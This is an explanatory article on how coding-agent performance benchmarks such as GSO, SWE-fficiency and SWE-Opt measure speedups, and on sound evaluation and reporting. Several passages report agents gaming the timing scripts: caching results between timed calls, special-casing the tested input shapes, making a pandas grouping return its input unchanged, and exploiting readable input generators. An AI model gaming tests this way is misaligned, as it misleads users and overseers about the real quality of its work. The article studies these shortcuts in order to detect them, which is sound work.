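| OpenHands, one attempt | 19.6% | 26% |
| OpenHands, best of five attempts | 26.5% | 68% |
| Repeated submissions with timings only | 29.4% | 46% |
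| The same with test results | 20.6% | 46% |
| The same with profiler summaries | 34.4% | 57% |
| PerfAgent (timings, tests and profiler) | 39.2% | 74% |

PerfAgent doubled the GSO result and nearly tripled the result on the other benchmark. It also beat the best of five OpenHands attempts, which Deng and colleagues picked using hidden test results that a real user wouldn't have. The five attempts cost $11.01 per GSO task, against $2.88 for PerfAgent.

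Test results alone didn't help on GSO. Although they raised the share of correct edits from 91.2 to 96.1 per cent, the share of tasks with a speedup of at least 1.2 fell from 67.6 to 47.1 per cent, probably because the agent became more cautious. When it also had the profiler, it could attempt bigger changes and still repair its mistakes. An agent that was only given instructions for running the profiler itself reached 44 per cent on SWE-fficiency-Lite but 16.7 per cent on GSO, slightly below the plain OpenHands result.

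The gains were smaller with Kimi K2, an older open model. PerfAgent raised its result from 3.9 to 5.9 per cent on GSO and from 22 to 32 per cent on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Deng and colleagues observed that open models often struggled to pick out the relevant information in the profiler's output.

A benchmark score measures a model and its tools together. In the AIMS Lab table, GPT-5.1 with PerfAgent scores nearly as high on GSO as much newer models.

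### One visible script or several hidden ones

PerfAgent matched the expert almost twice as often on SWE-fficiency-Lite as on GSO. Programming language explains some of this gap. On GSO tasks where the expert changed only Python, PerfAgent succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time, compared with 31.7 per cent on the rest. Python-only changes make up 88 per cent of SWE-fficiency-Lite and 41 per cent of GSO. The median expert change is also shorter in SWE-fficiency-Lite, at 20 lines compared with 140 in GSO.

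The choice of workloads probably matters too. PerfAgent keeps whichever edit is fastest on the visible script, and SWE-fficiency scores edits on that same script. In GSO, an edit that is fast only on the visible inputs can do worse on the hidden ones. OpenHands doesn't select edits this way, and it did no better on SWE-fficiency-Lite (26 per cent) than on GSO's Python-only tasks (31.0 per cent).

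Ma and colleagues saw the same risk in their results. Some models got large speedups by writing code for the exact array shapes or data types in the script, and a slightly different input would have removed those speedups. One agent made a grouping operation in pandas return its input unchanged.

The way a script measures time can also allow shortcuts. SWE-fficiency's script repeats the same operation many times within one process, so a program that stores its first answer can return it almost instantly on later calls. In the experiment with timings only, GPT-5.1 at first matched the expert on 62 per cent of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks, but Deng and colleagues' detector flagged 18 of those 62 edits. Fourteen of the 18 stored results or other information between calls. When the agent's script timed only the first call, the number of flagged edits fell to three. With flagged edits excluded, the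 share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 matched the expert barely changed, from 44 to 46 per cent, so the original 62 per cent was inflated mainly by shortcuts.

Results also vary with the measuring set-up. On an Amazon server, Deng and colleagues re-timed edits supplied with GSO and got 20.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 in OpenHands, before removing shortcuts. The AIMS Lab table lists 15.1 per cent. If both figures describe the same edits, the difference is larger than the gap between the top three models in that table. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines the problem more systematically by re-running the expert changes for all 740 tasks in GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency on four types of Google Cloud machine. Most of the changes could still run. Even so, according to the paper, leaderboard scores can reflect unstable timings and the peculiarities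 of each scoring rule as well as an agent's progress.

### Correct edits with no detectable gain

SWE-Opt compares memory use as well as speed. Sarıkayak and colleagues released it as SWE-Pro in June 2026 and revised it in November. They wrote a performance test with adjustable inputs for each of its 102 tasks. For example, one pandas task is to speed up replacing values in a column, and its test varies the column's length and the number of values to replace.

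The models worked in two settings. In the single-shot setting, a model received either the source files that the expert had changed or files found by keyword search, and returned one edit without running anything. In the agent setting, the model explored the project for up to 50 turns using the OpenCode framework. The single-shot rows below are for the expert's files. A change is detectable if it clears the benchmark's noise filter.

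| | Passes the tests | Detectable change in running time | Mean speedup in those tasks | Detectable change in peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-shot** | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.4% | 3.9% | 0.69 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 2.0% | 6.67 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 50.0% | 12.7% | 1.27 | None |
| **Agents** | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 1.18 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.3% | 14.7% | 25.29 | 2.0% |
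| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 94.1% | 17.6% | 1.29 | None |
| **Experts** | – | 93.1% | 15.48 | 70.6% |

The models were much more reliable when they worked as agents, but on roughly 70 to 77 per cent of the tasks their edits were correct and had no clear effect on running time. The share of tasks that improved may be lower than the table suggests, because a detectable change can also be a slowdown. There were almost no memory savings, although the agents' instructions listed peak memory and time-weighted memory as goals alongside speed.

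No model leads on every measure in the single-shot results. GPT-5.2 passes the tests most often, Gemini 3.1 Flash has the most detectable changes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest mean speedup. Ranking by pass rate alone would put GPT-5.2 first, even though its detectable changes, on only four tasks, slowed the code to 0.69 times its original speed on average.

Claude's mean speedups come from very few tasks, two for the single-shot figure of 6.67 and 15 for the agent figure of 25.29. If 14 of those 15 had sped up by a factor of only 1.29, Gemini's average, the remaining one would have to run about 360 times as fast as before. Claude's agent has a higher mean speedup than the experts, but the experts' mean covers 95 tasks.

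The most extreme figure in the paper is a 3,556-fold reduction in time-weighted memory, which Claude achieved in the single-shot setting with files from the keyword search. Sarıkayak and colleagues attribute it to one task, the change to xarray's rolling windows, where Claude removed a repeated slicing step. However, the reductions they plot for that task reach only about 490, so its harmonic mean across workloads can't be higher than that. The published share of 2.0 per cent also implies that two tasks entered the average. Either the second task had a reduction of over 6,600, or the paper's figures are inconsistent. In both cases, the 3,556-fold figure is almost no evidence of how well Claude usually saves memory.

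Even the pass rate combines the ability to write correct code with the ability to format edits. Kimi K2.5 passed the tests on only 18.6 per cent of the single-shot tasks, mostly because the evaluator couldn't apply its edits. An edit had to quote the old code exactly, including the spacing, and only 30.4 per cent of Kimi's could be applied. Of those, 61 per cent passed, compared with 54 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash. The agent setting avoids this problem because the model changes the files directly.

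### Why GPT-5.2's results differ so much

GPT-5.2 wrote correct code that ran faster than the expert's on 52 per cent of SWE-fficiency's tasks, but it had a detectable effect on running time in at most 14.7 per cent of SWE-Opt's tasks. Both benchmarks include tasks from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray, so differences in the software seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

SWE-Opt's strict noise filter can't explain it either. The filter hides small gains, but the experts' changes passed it on 93.1 per cent of the tasks. If GPT-5.2 had matched the expert on half of the tasks, most of those successes would have passed too.

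A more likely explanation is that the two benchmarks give the agent different information about the slow operation. SWE-fficiency provides a script that runs the operation, so the agent can time each edit to see whether it helped. In SWE-Opt, the agent receives a description and a function name, and has to write its own test. If it tests small inputs, it may see no difference in speed and settle for a harmless edit. The PerfAgent experiments support this explanation, since better information about running time improved GPT-5.1's results the most.

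Other differences probably contribute to the gap. SWE-Opt's agents had 50 turns, against 100 actions in SWE-fficiency. They were also told not to improve one measure by making another substantially worse, which rules out some uses of extra memory to gain speed. SWE-Opt also measures several configurations, so an edit tailored to one input counts for less. Sarıkayak and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the models' reasoning about performance, but they didn't test agents with a workload script or a profiler. Running the same agents with and without the script would show how much of the gap comes from the missing information.

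Being able to measure performance seems to help a model more than being told where to edit. In SWE-Perf, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut runtime by 1.24 per cent when it was given the exact functions and files the expert had edited, but by 2.26 per cent when it worked as an agent and had to find the right place itself.

### Mature libraries and deliberately slow programs

Models appear far stronger on PERFOPT-Bench, a set of 12 deliberately slow C programs from Cui and colleagues. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 achieved average speedups of about 7 to 9 times on these programs, although they match the expert on fewer than half of GSO's tasks.

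The two results are compatible. Many developers have already worked on libraries such as NumPy, so the obvious inefficiencies are mostly gone, and even the experts' median speedup in GSO is only 2.43. A program slowed down on purpose contains at least one large inefficiency, which the agent can often undo. PERFOPT-Bench also compares each program with its slow baseline, so a speedup of 7 earns full credit even if 20 was possible, whereas GSO gives no credit to an agent that falls well short of the expert.

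Which situation is more realistic depends on the code. A company's internal code may have had little attention from performance specialists, so its potential speedups could be closer to those in PERFOPT-Bench. The maintainers of a popular numerical library should expect results more like GSO's.

### Newer models

SWE-Opt tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash as agents, but these were no longer among the strongest models when the paper was revised in November 2026. The best score on GSO rose from under 5 per cent to 44 per cent in about a year, and the table of GSO scores also leaves out the leading models of late 2026. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 achieved a speedup of at least 1.25 every time on the 32 scientific programs of Accelerate Bench.

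In a November 2026 report on how well AI systems can do AI research, METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This comparison is in one respect fairer than those in GSO and SWE-Opt, because the people METR tested could fail at the tasks, whereas in those benchmarks the model is compared with a change that was included because it succeeded. METR's finding makes the low scores of SWE-Opt's agents a poor guide to what AI can now do, but because of this difference it doesn't imply that current models would match the expert on nearly every SWE-Opt task.

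Newer tests also give agents more time. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* (September 2026) covers 34 tasks, some of which involve performance engineering, and allows up to 20 hours per run. Evidence on memory lags behind evidence on speed. GSO and SWE-fficiency record only running time, so their rising scores do not show whether newer models would also find the memory savings that experts found in 70.6 per cent of SWE-Opt's tasks.

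## How should an evaluation be run and reported?

An early mistake in an evaluation can make all the later measurements worthless. A sensible order of steps is:

1. State what the score should predict, including the machine, the typical inputs and the cost of a failed edit, because the later choices depend on it.
2. Time the reference solution against the baseline program on the chosen workloads, because a task can't reveal a model's skill if even the expert's version looks no faster.
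3. Time identical programs against each other, because any speedup between them is error.
4. Fix the thresholds, fallback scores, time limits and type of average before seeing results, so that nobody can choose the rules that favour a particular model.
5. Test correctness on inputs that played no part in selecting the outputs, because selection favours programs that happen to suit the inputs used for it.
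6. Measure running time, then peak memory in a separate run, because memory tools slow programs down.

### Checking the tasks and the set-up

Many published tasks would fail the check on the reference solution. Le and colleagues found this for short programs, and *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* found it for repositories. The repository study replayed each expert change 12 times, three times on each of four machine types. It counted the tasks where the change was faster than the baseline in every replay, and the tasks where it also met the benchmark's own inclusion rule every time.

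| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 replays | Meets the inclusion rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Requiring a task to pass all 12 replays is strict, because a task with an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each one would pass all 12 only 54 per cent of the time. This may explain many of the GSO failures, since the benchmark's median expert change still cut running time by 54 per cent. SWE-Perf has a more serious problem, because its median change was 0.03 per cent by the benchmark's own cautious measure, while results for a typical task varied by 1.4 percentage points between replays.

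Comparing identical programs exposed a false 12 per cent speedup in PIE's control experiment, and the same kind of check works for whole agents. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, two models each attempted the same four tasks 20 times at each of two randomness settings. On one task, Qwen3.8-27B's speedups ranged from 0.51 to 100 at the default setting because the agent chose different algorithms in different runs.

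If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup between identical runs, and each of two agents attempts n tasks once, the smallest true ratio that an evaluator will detect 80 per cent of the time is about

exp(2.8 × s × √(2/n))

This assumes that one agent is faster by the same factor on every task. In half of the groups of runs, s was between 0.45 and 1.03. With 40 tasks, those values give a detectable ratio of 1.3 to 1.9, close to the paper's range of 1.3 to 2.0. Detecting a 10 per cent difference would take roughly 350 to 1,800 tasks.

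The inputs for the final test should also come from a different generator than the practice inputs, one that agents can't read. In one *HPCAgent-Bench* task, the program has to find a match in a list, and agents could read the code that generated the practice inputs. That code always put the only match in the same part of the list. Twelve final answers searched there first, so they passed on every input the code could produce but failed when an earlier match existed. Fresh random numbers from the same generator would not have exposed this error, but the final test did because its generator was different and hidden from the agents.

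### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

Even with perfect timing, a benchmark's scores could change if it used other tasks of the same kind. The evaluator can estimate how much they would vary with the bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. Each draw contains as many tasks as the benchmark. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated scores form a 95 per cent confidence interval. When comparing two models, the evaluator should use the same draw for both and record the difference or ratio between their scores each time, so that a draw with many hard tasks affects both models.

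A confidence interval calculated this way is accurate only if the tasks are independent. The 978 test programs in PIE come from 41 problems, about 24 programs per problem, and a model that knows a faster method for one problem can probably use it on many of that problem's programs. Suppose a model speeds up half of the programs. If all 978 results were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about ±3 percentage points. If the programs for each problem all succeeded or failed together, there would be only 41 independent results, and the interval would be about ±15 points.

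The true uncertainty is probably somewhere between. For m programs per problem and a correlation ρ between results on the same problem, n programs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, PIE's 978 programs are worth about 124. The bootstrap takes the correlation into account if the evaluator draws 41 whole problems, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the programs that belong to each.

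PIE's programs are also spread very unevenly over the problems, so a few popular problems can dominate an average. Kim and colleagues therefore made a balanced subset of 255 programs for their study of ECO. If these are spread evenly over all 41 problems, they give about as much information as 99 independent programs, assuming the same correlation. Dropping three quarters of the programs would then lose only about a fifth of the information.

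Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. Given a plain instruction, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 33.6 per cent of the programs right, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs. This standard deviation reflects the randomness of the model's outputs but not the choice of problems, which under the assumptions above would give a standard error of nearly 5 points.

### A report on two models

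Suppose a company wants a model to speed up its data-processing programs. It has thorough tests and keeps the original program whenever an edit fails them, but it doesn't time the edits. An evaluator gives two models 100 tasks from 100 different problems, with one output per task. Every baseline program has a peak memory of 100 MB. These invented results give the speedup and peak memory of each output:

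| Tasks | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8, with 400 MB | 2, with 80 MB |
| 40 | 1.5, with 80 MB | 2, with 100 MB |
| 10 | 0.8, with 100 MB | 2, with 100 MB |
| 20 | wrong | 1, with 100 MB |
| 5 | wrong | 0.8, with 100 MB |
| 5 | wrong | wrong |

The evaluator has chosen geometric means in advance, with a fallback score of 1.0 for wrong programs and the measured value for correct ones, even if they are slower. The report gives approximate 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

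| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 70% (61–79) | 95% (90–99) |
| Correct and faster | 60% (50–69) | 70% (61–79) |
| Correct but slower | 10% (5–16) | 5% (1–10) |
| Joint speed score | 1.74 (1.49–2.04) | 1.61 (1.50–1.72) |
| Peak memory reduction | 0.83 (0.74–0.93) | 1.05 (1.03–1.06) |
| Better on both speed and memory | 40% (31–50) | 20% (12–28) |

Model X improves both speed and memory on twice as many tasks as model Y, but its code uses more memory on average because 20 of its edits quadruple peak memory. Its joint speed score is 1.09 times Y's, but the interval, 0.95 to 1.25, includes 1, so the evaluation doesn't establish which model is better on speed.

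The comparison of X and Y doesn't establish that they are equally good either. *HPCAgent-Bench* treats two set-ups as equivalent in speed only if the data rule out a difference of a factor of 1.2 or more, and calls the result inconclusive if the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. This comparison is inconclusive by that standard.

The next table shows the effect of changing one scoring rule at a time. A lead is clear if the 95 per cent interval for the comparison excludes a tie.

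| Scoring | Model X | Model Y | Ahead | Clear lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1.74 | 1.61 | X | No |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.58 | 1.69 | X | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | 1.40 | 1.51 | Y | No |
| Failures count as 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.55 | Y | No |
| Memory limit of 256 MB | 1.15 | 1.61 | Y | Yes |

A fallback score of 0.5 suits a company that discovers a failure only after a full run. If the failed program takes as long as the original, running both doubles the job's time. X leads for any fallback score above about 0.72. With the memory limit, X's 20 fastest programs no longer fit, so the company keeps the original for those tasks.

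One clear lead favours X and the other favours Y, although every row uses the same programs. The company has to choose between them based on its own circumstances. If its servers allow only 256 MB per program, it should choose Y, however large X's arithmetic mean is.

### Is a headline number still needed?

The scoring rule also affects how real models rank. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* compares eight models that have public results on both GSO and SWE-fficiency. The two leaderboards order 9 of the 28 pairs of models differently, and GPT-5 ranks second on SWE-fficiency but seventh on GSO. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule reduces the 9 pairs to 6, so the scoring rule explains only part of the difference.

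The worst ten of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks account for 58.5 to 82.8 per cent of the total that determines each model's harmonic mean. Raising the minimum score for a task from 0.001 to 0.5 changed the rank of six of the eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, swapping places with Claude Opus 4.5.

There are good reasons to publish more than one number, but a leaderboard still has to rank the models. Without an official score, every developer can advertise whichever figure makes its own model look best. A headline score is useful if its designers choose it for a stated purpose and publish the results for each task, so that readers with another purpose can calculate their own.

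The best score usually depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the aim is to shorten a known set of jobs, the best score is the ratio of total running times, with each job weighted by how often it runs. A geometric mean suits a comparison of optimisation skill across unrelated programs. If users need a program to meet a fixed deadline, the score should be the share of tasks on which it does. Any of these scores can include memory as a limit, which avoids an arbitrary conversion rate between megabytes and seconds. The designers should also report how much of the score comes from the few most influential tasks.

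Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each program so that it can favour some programs over others. Raw speedup is a poor choice for varied tasks. If one problem allows a speedup of 100 and another only 1.3, their rewards aren't comparable. *RLPF* (2026) instead describes a reward based on ranking correct programs by relative efficiency. A ranking can still reward a program that came first only through timing noise. Treating differences smaller than the noise as ties would reduce this risk.

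Chambon and colleagues report that timing noise can also overwhelm the reward signal. With their redesigned training, the share of a 32-billion-parameter model's outputs that were correct and met their "top 50 per cent" speed standard rose from 30.7 to 50.4 per cent. The published score can differ from the training reward, and a separate measure can reveal whether a model has merely learned to exploit its reward.

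### Other machines and repeated runs

A speedup measured on one machine may not carry over to another. *HPCAgent-Bench* re-graded finished programs on a second machine with different processors. It excluded the 29 per cent of C programs that used instructions specific to the original type of processor. Of the rest, 99 per cent were still correct, so about 70 per cent of all the C programs worked on both machines.

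The order of the speedups was similar on the two machines, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for C (1 would mean the same order), but their size differed. The average speedup of the C programs was 1.61 times as large on the second machine, which had 72 processor cores. A report should therefore name the machine, and the evaluator should time the baseline again on any new one. If users have many kinds of computer, a second machine in the evaluation is worth the expense, and programs that don't run on it should count as failures.

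Repeating the timing usually takes little time. Running two one-second programs 30 times for each of 100 tasks takes 100 minutes. Having the models write new programs can be far more expensive. Kadam ran every configuration of the October 2026 re-evaluation three times. The whole project used 13.7 million model requests and cost about $64,000 in fees, excluding model training.

When the budget allows a fixed number of model runs, new tasks are worth more than repeats. With n independent tasks and r runs per task, the variance of an average score is

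(variance between tasks + variance between runs / r) / n

Suppose the logarithms of the speedups have a standard deviation of 0.5 between tasks and 0.5 between runs on the same task. With 120 model runs, attempting 120 tasks once each gives a geometric mean with a standard error of about 6 per cent, while attempting 40 tasks three times each gives about 9 per cent. Repeats are still worthwhile when no more good tasks exist, and a few are necessary to estimate how much the results vary between runs.

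### Equal budgets and a second measure

Many techniques for improving a model's code call the model several times, so part of their benefit may come from the extra attempts. To control for this, Kadam compared six techniques with a best-of-four method, allowing four model calls per task in each case. The six techniques included planning, self-critique and review by the same model in a fresh conversation. The best-of-four method generated four outputs and used the public tests and automatic code checkers to pick one. Testing the six techniques on four models gave 24 comparisons on each benchmark.

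| Benchmark | What it measures | Technique scored higher than best of four | Higher by more than the 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Running time | 22 of 24 | 10 |
| EffiBench-X | Running time | 21 of 24 | 7 |
| EvalPerf | Instruction count | 5 of 24 | 1 |

Kadam gives more weight to EvalPerf, because instruction counts are less noisy, and concludes that it doesn't confirm the gains in running time. The Mercury result is also weaker than it looks, because all six techniques are compared with the same best-of-four score for each model. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, that score was 72.3, and five of the six techniques beat it. But a single output without any technique scored 78.6, higher than all six.

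Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. All 22 that aim at efficiency produced faster programs than a single plain output on EffiBench, but only nine raised the EvalPerf score. Random timing noise probably doesn't explain the EffiBench gains, because only two of the other 44 techniques produced faster programs there. The gains may be real but specific to EffiBench's tasks, or they may come from something instruction counts don't capture, such as better use of the processor's caches. Measuring both running time and instruction counts on the same programs would help show which explanation is right.

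With so many comparisons, some techniques will look successful by luck. Only one of the 66 beat best-of-n sampling on its main measure by more than the 95 per cent margin, while chance alone would produce about two. That one was a technique for making code more readable, so no efficiency technique passed this test.

The re-evaluation also qualifies the finding, drawn from short programs, that more capable models don't write more efficient code. Across the same thirteen models, the correlation between solving contest problems and efficiency was only 0.22 on EvalPerf and 0.15 on Mercury. On repositories, success at general programming tasks correlated at 0.95 with GSO scores and 0.98 with SWE-fficiency scores. Three weak models near the bottom of every repository benchmark probably raise these correlations, but the contrast suggests that general ability matters much more when a model has to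 find the slow code in a large project.
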